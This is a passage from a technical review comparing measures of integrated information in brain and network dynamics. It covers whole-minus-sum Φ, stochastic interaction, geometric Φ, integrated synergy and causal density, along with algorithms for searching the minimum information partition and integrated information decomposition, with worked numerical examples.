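With more than one partition to choose from, he takes the one that makes the expression in square brackets largest.

The difficulty is Red, the redundancy. Researchers don't agree on how to define it, and the generally accepted conditions require only that it lie between zero and the information in the less informative part. For Gaussian signals, Mediano and colleagues set it at the top of that range, which simplifies the formula to

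ψ = I(X(t); X(t+τ)) − max { I(M1(t); X(t+τ)), I(M2(t); X(t+τ)) }.

In the coupled pair, each unit carries 0.318 nats of information about the next state of both, so ψ is 0.511 − 0.318 = 0.193 nats. Other definitions of redundancy could give any value from zero to 0.193 nats.

The Gaussian rule also fails Oizumi, Amari and colleagues' requirement for independent parts. Consider two units that never interact, each of which keeps 0.8 of its present value and adds its own noise. Each carries 0.511 nats about its own future, and the whole carries 1.022. The rule subtracts only one unit's information from this total, so ψ is 0.511 nats, more than twice the coupled pair's score. The error arises because the rule treats equal amounts of information as shared, even when the information is unrelated. With zero redundancy, ψ would correctly be 0.

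Causal density doesn't compare a whole with its parts. It averages the transfer entropy, which is the amount by which one part's present state improves the prediction of another part's next state, once the observer knows everything else:

TE(i → j) = I(Mᵢ(t); Mⱼ(t+τ) | all parts except i at time t)

CD = (1 / r(r−1)) Σ TE(i → j),

where r is the number of parts and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. For Gaussian signals, each transfer entropy is half the logarithm of a ratio of determinants. The numerator is the determinant of part j's prediction error without part i's state, and the denominator is the same determinant with it. Causal density can't be negative, and Mediano and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the information in the whole.

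### All six on the coupled pair

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues tested their measures on the coupled pair while increasing the correlation between the two units' noise, and Mediano and colleagues did the same with theirs. The table gives the exact values in nats. The information in the whole is 0.511 in every column, because correlated noise makes the units' states more alike without making the next state easier to predict from the present one.

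| Measure | Noise correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.086 | −0.203 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction (Φ_SI) | 0.211 | 0.277 | 0.861 |
| Decoder-based Φ (Φ*) | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Geometric Φ (Φ_G) | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Integrated synergy (ψ), Gaussian rule | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

Whole-minus-sum Φ becomes negative at a noise correlation of about 0.15. As the correlation approaches 1, stochastic interaction exceeds the information in the whole and grows without limit. Stochastic interaction equals the sum of the two transfer entropies plus the mutual information between the two units' noise. At a noise correlation of 0.9, this mutual information accounts for 0.830 of its 0.861 nats.

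Mediano and colleagues think a good measure should fall to zero as the noise becomes identical, because the whole then becomes a collection of copies. Only Φ*, ψ and causal density pass this test. But the test is appropriate only if integration requires the parts to differ. Φ_G measures something narrower, which is how much the connections contribute to prediction. The connections are the same in every column, so Φ_G is right to stay constant. It may not be constant for other kinds of systems, since an anonymous reviewer told Mediano and colleagues that it falls with noise correlation in discrete ones.

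They also varied the coupling strength. As it increases, every measure rises except whole-minus-sum Φ, which rises and then falls. Whole-minus-sum Φ is already −0.018 nats when the coupling is 0.45 instead of 0.4, even with no shared noise.

These six are a few of many possible measures. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark classifies measures by how they approximate the system as two separate ones (five options), which probability distributions they compare (four), what they treat as known about the present state (three), and how they measure the distance between distributions (seven). Of the 420 combinations, many are identical to others or fail his requirements, for example that a measure be non-negative and practical to compute. Stochastic interaction meets these requirements, but whole-minus-sum Φ does not because it can be negative. Φ_G and ψ fall outside the scheme.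 Tegmark also notes that the theory requires zero integration when information flows only one way, as from the retina to the rest of the brain. Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ_SI and Φ* all fail that condition. His Gaussian formula for mismatched decoding fixes β at 1, which makes a large difference when the parts are similar. In the last column of the table, it would give 0.108 nats instead of 0.001.

### Larger networks

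Mediano and colleagues then computed all six measures on eight-node networks with the same kind of linear dynamics to see which measures reflect dynamical complexity. By this they mean that a system acts as one while its parts still behave differently. One network came from Barrett and Seth, who had used a genetic algorithm to find connection weights that give a high Φ. Mediano and colleagues also generated 50 random networks for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. The table compares what happened in each setting as the noise correlation increased.

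| Measure | Coupled pair | Optimised network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | falls below zero | stays positive | falls |
| Φ_SI | rises without limit | rises without limit | rises |
| Φ* | falls to zero | falls slightly | rises |
| Φ_G | constant | rises slightly | rises moderately |
| ψ | falls to zero | rises slightly | falls |
| Causal density | falls to zero | falls slightly | falls |

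Mediano and colleagues favour Φ*, ψ and causal density, but of the three, only causal density changes in the same direction in every network as noise correlation increases. Φ* rises with noise correlation in the random networks, and ψ rises with it in the optimised one. Both results conflict with how these measures behaved in the coupled pair, which was the reason for favouring them.

The rest of the case for the three preferred measures comes from the random networks. All the measures except Φ_G were highest at an intermediate density of connections. However, Mediano and colleagues attribute the decline at high density to their having scaled every network to the same overall coupling strength, which made the connections weaker in networks that had more of them. They also plotted each measure against the average correlation between nodes, reasoning that a complex system should be neither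 uncorrelated nor uniform. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density peaked in the middle range. Φ_SI had a slight peak but mostly rose with correlation, and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell. The networks were spread fairly evenly over the range of correlations, so uneven sampling does not explain the peaks. The correlation results favour Φ_G as much as the three preferred measures.

They next compared six architectures without noise correlation. Barrett and Seth had optimised two of them for high Φ, one with weighted connections and one with connections that were either present or absent. Another was a small-world network, made by adding two long-range connections to a two-way ring.

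| Ranked by | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Information in the whole, Φ_G, ψ | one-way ring, weighted optimised, two-way ring, small-world, unweighted optimised, fully connected |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ* | one-way ring, weighted optimised, unweighted optimised, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Φ_SI, causal density | weighted optimised, one-way ring, unweighted optimised, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |
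| Small-world index | weighted optimised, small-world, unweighted optimised, fully connected, two-way ring, one-way ring |

The measures agree here much better than they did when the noise varied. All of them rank the fully connected network last and put the one-way ring and the weighted optimised network in the first two places. But Φ_G and ψ rank the six networks in exactly the same order as the time-delayed mutual information of the whole system, which can be calculated without dividing the system into parts.

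The ranking of the networks also depends on the overall coupling strength. Mediano and colleagues scaled each network's connection matrix so that its largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.9. When they scaled it to 0.5 instead, as Barrett and Seth had done, the two optimised networks overtook the one-way ring and had the highest whole-minus-sum Φ.

The small-world index describes only a network's wiring. It is high when the network has many tightly knit groups but short paths between any two nodes, compared with a random network of the same density. Mediano and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of about −0.4 between the ranking by this index and the rankings by Φ_G, Φ*, ψ and the information in the whole. They conclude that structurally more complex networks integrate less information. But the rankings printed in their paper give correlations of only −0.2 for Φ_G, ψ and the information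 in the whole, and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even −0.4 would be weak evidence. A safer conclusion is that the measures don't track this kind of structural complexity.

### Limits of the comparison

No two measures agreed in every test. This result is solid, because one counterexample is enough to show that two measures disagree. The preference for Φ*, ψ and causal density is less secure. Every network was linear and Gaussian, so the comparison didn't include exclusive-or or any other nonlinear synergy, the kind of integration ψ was meant to capture. It also didn't include two unconnected units with memory, the case in which the Gaussian rule for ψ gives a wrong result.

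Mediano and colleagues considered only partitions into two equal halves. This let them search the same partitions for every measure and avoid correcting for parts of unequal size, but it can miss the natural division of a system. For example, a network of two unconnected groups, one with three nodes and one with five, should score zero, but it can score higher because every split into four and four divides the larger group.

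They also took the covariances from the model's equations instead of estimating them from a recording, so their results don't show which measure works best with short or noisy data. For continuous signals that aren't Gaussian, they know of no general method for computing Φ*, Φ_G or ψ, but nearest-neighbour estimators exist for whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ_SI and causal density.

Finally, none of the networks had a known correct value of integration. In very small systems, the theory's own Φ can serve as a reference, and *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) tested whether simpler measures correlate with it. Mediano and colleagues instead judged the measures by whether they behaved as dynamical complexity should. A researcher who wants to measure the strength of connections could reasonably choose differently.

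## How is the weakest division of the system found?

To find the minimum information partition, an analyst has to search all the ways of dividing the channels. Mediano and colleagues avoided most of this search by comparing only equal halves. A division other than the minimum can make unconnected groups look integrated, as the example of two separate pairs of copying units showed. Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the minimum with a "principle of minimal existence", which holds that a system is no more unified than it is across its weakest division.

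### Counting the candidates

The number of ways to partition n channels is the nth Bell number, which counts the undivided system as a partition. A bipartition has exactly two parts, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of them. An even bipartition has two parts of equal size.

| Channels | All partitions | Bipartitions | Even bipartitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,140 | 127 | 35 |
| 20 | about 5.2 × 10¹³ | 524,287 | 92,378 |
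| 100 | about 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ | about 5.0 × 10²⁸ |

The number of even bipartitions nearly doubles with each added channel, so searching only these is still infeasible for a recording of 100 channels. Mediano and colleagues say, incorrectly, that the computation needed for this search grows only with the square of the number of channels.

For some measures, the minimum over all partitions is always at a bipartition, because dividing a part further can't lower the measure. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, point this out for the measures they study, which include stochastic interaction (Φ_SI) and geometric Φ (Φ_G) but not whole-minus-sum Φ. Considering only bipartitions can change the result for whole-minus-sum Φ. For example, when four units permanently hold the same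 random bit, whole-minus-sum Φ is −1 across every bipartition and −3 when each unit is a separate part.

### Why the search cuts off single channels

In a network of 100 channels, an even bipartition separates 2,500 pairs of channels, but a cut that isolates one channel separates only 99. If the links are of similar strength, the second cut loses less information. Short recordings further favor the uneven cut, because chance correlations also add up over the pairs that a cut separates.

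The effect appears even in a symmetrical system of four units, where each unit's next value is 0.1 times the sum of all four present values, plus independent noise of variance 1. Φ_SI is 0.032 nats if we cut off one unit and 0.043 nats if we divide the units into two pairs. The search therefore isolates one unit, even though that unit is no different from the others.

Balduzzi and Tononi countered this by dividing each candidate's value by a normalising factor before comparing the candidates. For r parts, the factor is

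K = (r − 1) × the smallest entropy of any part.

The analyst divides integrated information by K because two parts can't share more information than the smaller one holds, so a cut that isolates one channel can only have a low value. The analyst finds the partition with the lowest ratio, then reports the integrated information across it without dividing by K. In the system of four units, K is 1.44 nats for the single-unit cut and 2.88 nats for the even one. The ratios are 0.022 and 0.015, so the even cut is the weakest division and Φ_SI is 0.043 nats.

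But normalisation makes the result unstable. Suppose that in a system of binary units, the single-unit cut has a value of 0.10 bits and a K of 1 bit, while the even cut has a value of 0.39 bits and a K of 4 bits. The even cut has the lower ratio, so the analyst reports 0.39 bits. If the links between the halves strengthen slightly and the even cut's value rises to 0.41 bits, the single-unit cut has the lower ratio and the reported value drops to 0.10 bits. Without normalisation, a gradual change in the system can't cause such a jump, because the lowest of several gradually changing values also changes gradually. Mediano and colleagues, citing Barrett and Seth, say that numerical errors can cause instability too.

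With continuous signals, the choice of partition also depends on the unit of measurement, because K is based on an entropy. For example, in a system made of two unconnected copies of the coupled pair from the earlier sections, the correct division separates the copies and gives a Φ_SI of 0. If the analyst switches to a unit ten times larger, every recorded number is divided by ten and all the entropies become negative. The lowest ratio then belongs to the strongest division instead of the weakest. This division splits both pairs and gives a Φ_SI of 0.423 nats.

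### Queyranne's algorithm

A search can skip most partitions if the measure is submodular, meaning that adding a channel to a small set raises the measure at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy is submodular. For example, a new electrode usually adds more information to a set of two than to a set of twenty that includes those two, because the twenty already cover more of what it records.

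*Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (Hidaka and Oizumi, 2017) proves that the mutual information between a set of channels and all the remaining channels is submodular. It equals the entropy of the set plus the entropy of the rest, minus the entropy of the whole. The first two terms are submodular, and subtracting the third preserves this because it is the same for every division.

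Mutual information is also symmetric, and Queyranne had published a fast algorithm in 1998 for minimizing symmetric submodular functions. It starts with any unit and keeps adding the one most tightly bound to those already chosen, until all the units are in order. Of all the bipartitions that separate the last two units, the one that cuts off the last unit has the lowest mutual information, and the algorithm records this value. Any better bipartition must keep those two units together, so the algorithm fuses them into one and starts again. When only one fused unit is left, the lowest recorded value is the minimum.

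The number of times the algorithm evaluates the measure grows with the cube of the number of channels. For 20 channels, it needs 2,679 evaluations, compared with 524,287 for an exhaustive search. Hidaka and Oizumi found the weakest division of 40 channels in about a second and estimated that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. For 1,000 channels, their search took 2.7 hours. They also extended the algorithm to divisions into more than two parts, but each additional part multiplies the number of evaluations by roughly the cube of the number of channels.

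Their measure was the mutual information between the parts at one moment. Φ_SI and Φ_G instead compare past and future, but neither is submodular, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find their minimum. Kitazono and colleagues tested whether it does anyway. They simulated 100 networks of 14 units for each combination of two architectures and two noise levels, and checked the algorithm's results against an exhaustive search. The algorithm always found the minimum of Φ_SI. It also always found the minimum of Φ_G in networks with random connections, but only 97% of the time in networks made of two unconnected halves. In the failures, the value of Φ_G was only slightly too high, but the partition was badly wrong because the algorithm isolated one unit instead of separating the halves.

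The perfect score for Φ_SI in these simulations is weaker evidence than it seems. The connections were so weak that the largest eigenvalue of a typical network was about 0.1 in magnitude, compared with 0.9 in the six networks that Mediano and colleagues ranked. But the noise was correlated between units, and the mutual information between the parts' noise made up nearly all of Φ_SI. Because that mutual information is submodular, the algorithm was almost bound to succeed.

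A test on brain data is more convincing. Kitazono and colleagues used recordings from the surface of the cortex of an awake, blindfolded macaque called Chibi. They drew 14 of the 64 channels at random, 100 times, and the algorithm found the minimum every time for both measures. However, the test used only one minute of recording from one animal and did not include whole-minus-sum Φ or decoder-based Φ.

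They estimated from their timings that a search over 100 channels with Φ_SI would take 197 seconds, while an exhaustive search would take 1.16 × 10²⁵ seconds, millions of times the age of the universe. Φ_G is harder to compute, and their fitted curve implies that the search would take about 2.3 days.

### Random search

Markov chain Monte Carlo search doesn't depend on submodularity. It starts from a random bipartition and proposes moving one randomly chosen channel to the other side. It accepts any move that lowers Φ, and accepts a move that raises Φ by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where the analyst sets β. The search soon settles in the nearest low point if β is high, though that may not be the lowest, and explores widely without settling if β is low. Kitazono and colleagues therefore ran six searches with different values of β and occasionally swapped partitions between searches with neighbouring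 values.

This search and Queyranne's algorithm agreed in every simulated network, which had 50 units for Φ_SI and 20 for Φ_G. They also agreed on Φ_SI in all 15 one-minute segments of Chibi's 64 channels. Such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, so both probably found the minimum. In the 64-channel data, Queyranne's algorithm needed 87,423 evaluations, while the random search needed about 608,000 on average before it met its stopping criterion. The random search had usually reached its final answer after about 16,000 evaluations, but an analyst can't tell at that point that further searching won't improve it.

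Kitazono and colleagues recommend repeating both checks on any new dataset, first against an exhaustive search on small random subsets of channels and then against the random search on larger ones. They also warn that normalisation destroys submodularity, even for mutual information, so Queyranne's algorithm may then fail.

### Search guided by clustering

*Information Integration In Large Brain Networks*, a later paper by Toker and Sommer, looks for the normalised minimum of Φ_G. Its method treats the correlations between channels as a network and removes the weaker links at a series of thresholds. At each threshold, the spectral clustering algorithm proposes a division that cuts little of the network's total link strength while keeping the two sides roughly balanced. The analyst computes normalised Φ_G for each proposed division and keeps the one with the lowest value. The number of proposals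 doesn't depend on the number of channels, so the running time grows much more slowly than with Queyranne's algorithm.

Toker and Sommer first simulated 100 networks of 14 or 16 oscillators, and the method found the exact minimum in 95 of them. Networks of 50 to 300 oscillators are too large to search exhaustively, so they cut each one in half and checked whether the method found the cut. The mean difference in normalised Φ_G between the proposed and true divisions was below 0.001 bits at every size, but the divisions themselves matched less well as the networks grew. The Rand index, the proportion of channel pairs that both divisions put together or both put apart, exceeded 0.8 in 37 of 40 networks with 50 oscillators but in only 10 of 40 with 300. Toker and Sommer suggest that large networks have several divisions with nearly the same value. If so, the method may still estimate Φ_G well,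 but the division it finds is weak evidence of where the network separates.

The method did less well on brain recordings. It found the exact minimum in 46 of 112 sets of 14 electrodes from one macaque, Chibi, and in 67 of 112 from another, George. When applied to all 125 usable electrodes, it separated sensory areas at the back of the cortex from association areas at the front in both animals. Toker and Sommer compared this result with a random search, which they stopped after ten days, before it converged. None of the search's six partitions had a lower value in George, but two did in Chibi, by 0.0002 bits, and these resembled neither each other nor the front-to-back division. The front-to-back division is therefore one of several almost equally weak ones in Chibi.

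Toker and Sommer also used the method to study wiring in simulated networks of 100 oscillators. Φ_G rose with global efficiency (correlation 0.91), which is high when paths between nodes are short, and fell with modularity (correlation −0.90), which is high when nodes form separate clusters. However, rewiring more and more connections at random changed both properties together, so the simulations can't show which one matters.

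### One channel per part

The simplest shortcut is to make every channel a separate part, which requires no search. According to Mediano and colleagues, Arsiwalla and Verschure suggested always using this single-channel partition for Φ_SI, because its value is an upper bound on the minimum across partitions. Dividing a part means predicting its pieces separately and from less information, which can't reduce the uncertainty, so the single-channel partition has the highest Φ_SI.

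The bound can be very loose. For the two unconnected pairs, the single-channel partition gives 0.423 nats, although the minimum is 0. If the bound is close to zero, the minimum must be close to zero too, but a high value may only mean that some channels are strongly linked to their neighbours. The bound does not apply to whole-minus-sum Φ, as the example of four units with the same bit shows.

### The same measure under different rules

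The choice of partition can change which of two systems has the higher Φ_SI. The table gives Φ_SI in nats for the two unconnected pairs and for the four weakly linked units, with noise of variance 1 in both systems.

| Partition rule | Two unconnected pairs | Four weakly linked units |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bipartition | 0 | 0.032 |
| Lowest bipartition after normalisation | 0 | 0.043 |
| Every unit separate | 0.423 | 0.067 |

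The four linked units score as more integrated than the two pairs under either bipartition rule, but the two pairs score six times as high when every unit is treated as its own part.

How much the rule matters also depends on the measure. Toker and Sommer had earlier computed auto-regressive Φ (Φ_AR) and decoder-based Φ (Φ*) for 15 random networks of 12 nodes. The correlation between values across the minimum bipartition and values across the single-channel partition was 0.91 for Φ* but only 0.10 for Φ_AR. Fifteen networks are too few to estimate the Φ_AR correlation precisely, but the result gives no reason to expect the two rules to rank networks similarly with that measure.

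Using real recordings from Chibi, Kitazono and colleagues reported that Queyranne's algorithm was right in 100% of their 14-channel sets with Φ_G, while Toker and Sommer reported that it was right in only 18 of 112. Kitazono and colleagues were looking for the division with the lowest Φ_G, and Toker and Sommer for the one with the lowest normalised Φ_G. The two studies also prepared the signals differently, but the different targets are probably the main reason for the gap. Across both of Toker and Sommer's animals, the algorithm isolated a single electrode in 145 of 224 sets, whereas the division with the lowest normalised Φ_G did so in only 39.

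## How does redundancy distort the estimate?

Even across the right partition, a low whole-minus-sum Φ can mean either that the parts hardly affect each other or that redundancy cancels the effects they do have. To tell these cases apart, we have to break the time-delayed mutual information into smaller terms.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer distinguish redundancy from synergy in a framework called partial information decomposition (PID), which divides what two sources reveal about a target into redundancy (Red), the information unique to each source (Un₁ and Un₂) and synergy (Syn). Mutual information gives three equations, one for each source alone and one for both together, which aren't enough to determine the four terms. If each source carries 1 bit about the target and the two together carry 1.5 bits, one solution has 0.5 bits of redundancy and no synergy, and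 another has 1 bit of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Someone has to define one of the terms, usually redundancy, to calculate the other three by subtraction.

Critics soon found a case in which Williams and Beer's definition seems wrong. If the sources are two independent coins and the target is the pair of them, the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, although neither coin carries information about the other. The formula compares only how much the sources reveal, not whether they reveal the same thing. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best.

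### Sixteen terms

PID allows only one target. If the two units' present states are the sources and their joint next state is the target, PID shows where information comes from but not which unit receives it. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) divides the future in the same way as the past. The journal version, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* by Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, appeared in September 2025 after preprints in 2019 and 2021.

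At each moment, the two units can hold information in four ways: each unit holds it separately (Red), only the first holds it (Un₁), only the second holds it (Un₂), or only the two together hold it (Syn). Pairing each way in the past with each way in the future gives 16 terms. Red→Red, or double redundancy, is information that each unit holds in both the past and the future. Un₁→Un₂ is information that moves from the first unit to the second, Un₁→Red is information that starts in the first unit and ends up in both, and Syn→Syn is information that only the two units together hold at both times.

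Ordinary mutual information supplies nine equations for these terms. Four link one unit's past to one unit's future, two link the past of the whole to one unit's future, two link one unit's past to the future of the whole, and one links the past of the whole to its future. Mediano and colleagues explain in the supplement to their 2021 preprint that PID supplies six more, because the target can be either unit or both, in the future or in the past. A definition of double redundancy provides the sixteenth equation. However, the six PID equations can be used only after choosing a definition of ordinary redundancy.

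### Why whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts shared information

What the first unit tells us about its own future must be available from that unit alone in the past and readable from that unit alone in the future. Four terms meet both conditions:

I(M1(t); M1(t+τ)) = Red→Red + Red→Un₁ + Un₁→Red + Un₁→Un₁.

The second unit has the same four terms, with Un₂ in place of Un₁. The whole contains each of the 16 terms once. Subtracting the two parts from the whole gives each term the following weight in whole-minus-sum Φ.

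| Past ↓ / Future → | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Un₁ | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Un₂ | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Syn | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Six terms cancel because each occurs once in the whole and once in a single part. Double redundancy occurs once in the whole and once in each part, so its weight is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The nine terms with weight +1 are the two transfers between units and the seven terms that involve synergy in the past, the future or both. Hence

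Φ = transfer + synergy − double redundancy.

This result holds for every definition of redundancy, because the derivation doesn't depend on one. A negative Φ means that double redundancy exceeds the other nine terms combined, and a Φ of zero means that the two are equal. The nine terms can still be present in either case. For example, the two units with three memory cells each, from the first section, scored 0 while exchanging 2 bits at every step.

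If none of the 16 terms is negative, the nine integrating terms must add up to at least Φ. A clearly positive Φ is therefore evidence of integration, but a low Φ could occur with either weak or strong integration.

### Three ways to score one bit

Equal positive scores can still come from different kinds of integration. Mediano and colleagues illustrate this with three systems of two binary units, all starting from fair coin tosses. In the copy system, the second unit copies the first unit's bit, and the first unit gets a new coin toss. The downward XOR is the exclusive-or system described earlier. The parity-preserving system moves at random to one of the two states with the same parity, so the number of 1s stays even or stays odd. From 00, for example, it goes to 00 or 11 with equal probability.

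In each system, the present state halves the number of possible next states or sets one of the two next bits, so the whole system carries 1 bit of information about its future. No unit carries information about its own future, so Φ is 1 bit in all three systems. The table also includes other measures that the ΦID terms can help explain. Values are in bits, except for geometric Φ, for which only the sign is given.

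| System | Only non-zero term | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Integrated synergy (ψ) | Causal density | Geometric Φ (Φ_G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Un₁→Un₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| Downward XOR | Syn→Un₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | positive |
| Parity-preserving | Syn→Syn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the parity-preserving system, each unit's next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the two present bits are, so causal density and Φ_G are zero. The system does preserve parity, but this shows only in the two future bits taken together. The measures in the earlier comparison therefore disagree partly because they add up different terms, and collecting more data would not reconcile them.

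### Adding double redundancy back

The obvious repair is to add back the term that the formula subtracts once too often. Revised Φ is

Φ_R = Φ + double redundancy.

To compute it, Mediano and colleagues mainly use the minimum mutual information rule, which sets double redundancy to the smallest of the four informations that link one unit's past to one unit's future. For two units,

Φ_R = Φ + min I(Mᵢ(t); Mⱼ(t+τ)), with i and j each equal to 1 or 2.

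The repair works on the earlier examples. Two units that permanently hold the same bit now score −1 + 1 = 0. The units with three memory cells score 0 + 2 = 2 bits, the amount they exchange. The repair also resolves Griffith's complaint that duplicating a unit's rule lowered Φ from 0.5 to 0.189 bits. The four informations in the duplicated system are all 0.311 bits, so revised Φ is 0.189 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits, the same as without the duplicate.

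With this rule, revised Φ for two parts is never negative, whatever the distribution of the signals. Suppose that the smallest of the four informations is the one from the first unit's past to the second unit's future. By the chain rule, the whole carries at least

I(M1(t); M1(t+τ)) + I(M2(t); M2(t+τ) | M1(t)).

The second of these terms is at least I(M2(t); M2(t+τ)) − I(M1(t); M2(t+τ)), because knowing the first unit can remove no more information about the second unit's future than the first unit has about that future. Substituting this and rearranging gives Φ_R ≥ 0. The same argument works with the units exchanged. If the smallest value is instead one unit's information about its own future, Φ_R is the whole system's information about its future minus the other unit's information about its own future, which can't be negative either.

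Revised Φ also never exceeds the information in the whole, because the amount added back is no larger than either of the amounts subtracted. It is zero when the parts are independent or when the past carries no information about the future. It therefore meets all the requirements that Oizumi, Amari and colleagues set when they proposed decoder-based Φ.

### The coupled pair with shared noise

The coupled pair shows how redundancy builds up gradually. Each unit's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise with variance 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the two units' noise. Solving the Lyapunov equation as before gives the correlation between either unit's present value and either unit's next value:

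r = 0.8 (1 + ρ) / [ (1 + ρ) + 0.36 (1 − ρ) ].

All four past-to-future informations therefore equal −½ ln(1 − r²), while the whole has ln(5/3), or 0.511 nats, at every ρ. As ρ rises from 0 towards 1, r rises from 0.588 towards 0.8 and each unit's information rises from 0.212 towards 0.511 nats, so in the limit either unit alone predicts as much as the pair.

The table gives every ΦID term that is not zero, in nats, using the minimum rule for both ordinary and double redundancy.

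| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red→Red (double redundancy) | 0.212 | 0.357 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| Red→Syn | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Syn→Red | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Syn→Syn | 0.087 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.086 | −0.203 | −0.447 | −0.511 |
| Revised Φ | 0.298 | 0.154 | 0.032 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.5, the three synergistic terms add up to 0.154 nats, almost a third of the information in the whole, even though whole-minus-sum Φ is negative, which would suggest that the pair is less integrated than two separate units. Even without shared noise, double redundancy cancels more than two thirds of the integrating terms, because the coupling itself makes the units similar.

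Revised Φ falls to zero as the noise becomes identical, as decoder-based Φ and causal density do, so it doesn't measure connection strength either.

The same reversal occurs in a larger simulation. Mediano and colleagues used a model of 83 brain regions, wired according to human anatomical data, and averaged both measures over all pairs of regions. When they raised the overall coupling to the level at which firing rates increase sharply, whole-minus-sum Φ became strongly negative, while revised Φ reached its peak. In earlier work, the model best matched recordings from awake people near this level. The location of the peak is encouraging but doesn't validate revised Φ, since many properties of the model change when firing rates jump. The simulation also shows that analysts using different measures could draw opposite conclusions from the same signals.

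### Griffith's earlier route

Griffith had tried to remove the same fault in 2014 with integrated synergy, ψ. In ΦID terms, ψ is the bottom row of the table of weights:

ψ = Syn→Red + Syn→Un₁ + Syn→Un₂ + Syn→Syn.

ψ omits double redundancy, so it does not go negative in redundant systems. It also omits the two transfers and the three terms in which synergy appears only in the future, which is why it is 0 for the copy system. In the coupled pair without shared noise, ψ is 0.193 nats and revised Φ is 0.298 nats, and the difference is the Red→Syn term.

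Leaving out synergy in the future also makes ψ depend on the direction of time. Suppose the first unit's bit sets the parity of the next pair of bits, which are otherwise random. In this system ψ is 0, because the first unit alone carries all the available information about the future. If we run the recording backwards, ψ is 1 bit, whereas whole-minus-sum Φ and revised Φ are 1 bit in both directions. An analyst who wants only synergy among present causes may prefer ψ, but one who counts transfer as integration needs revised Φ.

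### What the repair still misses

Revised Φ changes the weight of only one term, so six terms in the table still have zero weight. For example, suppose the first unit's random bit sets the next bit of both units. The first unit drives the second, and causal density is 0.5 bits. But all the information is in Un₁→Red, which has zero weight, so whole-minus-sum Φ and revised Φ are both 0.

Such duplication seems to be common. Mediano and colleagues analysed 1,053 datasets, including brain scans, light from astronomical objects and simulated oscillators. Within each dataset, they correlated how much information each variable stored with how much it transferred to others. The mean correlation was 0.17, and it fell to −0.001 after they removed the influence of Un₁→Red, which is part of both quantities. Removing a shared component tends to lower a correlation, but the size of this fall suggests that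 duplication explained most of the average association.

The minimum rule also wrongly treats equal amounts of information as the same information. For example, suppose two units have two memory cells each, and all four cells hold independent random bits. At each step, each unit keeps the bit in its first cell and swaps the bit in its second cell with the other unit. Two bits move between the units, and whole-minus-sum Φ is correctly 2 bits. The units never hold any information in common, so the original formula subtracts nothing twice. But each unit's past carries 1 bit about each unit's future, so the minimum rule gives a double redundancy of 1 bit, and adding that bit back raises revised Φ to 3 bits.

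The individual terms can be even less reliable. In the example from section three, two unconnected Gaussian units each keep 0.8 of their present value, and the whole carries 1.022 nats. With the minimum rule, Syn→Syn alone is 1.022 nats, as if the pair stored everything jointly, and four other terms are −0.511 nats each. These errors cancel in revised Φ, which is 0 for these two units, but not in ψ. A study that reports single ΦID terms therefore depends more on the definition of redundancy than one that reports revised Φ.

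### How much the definition can change the result

The definition has changed between versions. In 2019, Mediano and colleagues derived the terms from a definition of unique information and tested the correction on a pair of noisy logic gates. In 2021, they mainly used an extension of common change in surprisal (CCS), a redundancy measure by Ince, and repeated the analyses with the minimum rule. The 2025 version mainly uses the minimum rule and repeats the analyses with the CCS extension.

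For each sample, a pair of earlier and later states, CCS calculates whether each unit's past made each unit's observed future more or less likely. It estimates the overlap only from samples in which all these changes, and the change for the whole, have the same sign. The formula printed in 2021 adds up these overlaps without dividing by the number of samples, so programming it literally gives a value that grows with the length of the recording.

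We can put limits on revised Φ without settling which definition of redundancy is right. If none of the 16 terms is negative, double redundancy can't exceed any of the four past-to-future informations, because it is part of each. The minimum rule therefore gives the largest revised Φ possible without negative terms. The smallest is whole-minus-sum Φ, or zero if that is negative. For the coupled pair, the limits in nats are as follows.

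| Revised Φ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible value | 0.086 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest possible value | 0.298 | 0.154 | 0.032 | 0 |

When the noise is almost identical, every definition without negative terms must give a revised Φ close to zero. All three versions of the work report that revised Φ approaches zero as the noise correlation rises, but this is little evidence that the definitions agree at lower correlations. Without shared noise, the largest value is more than three times the smallest.

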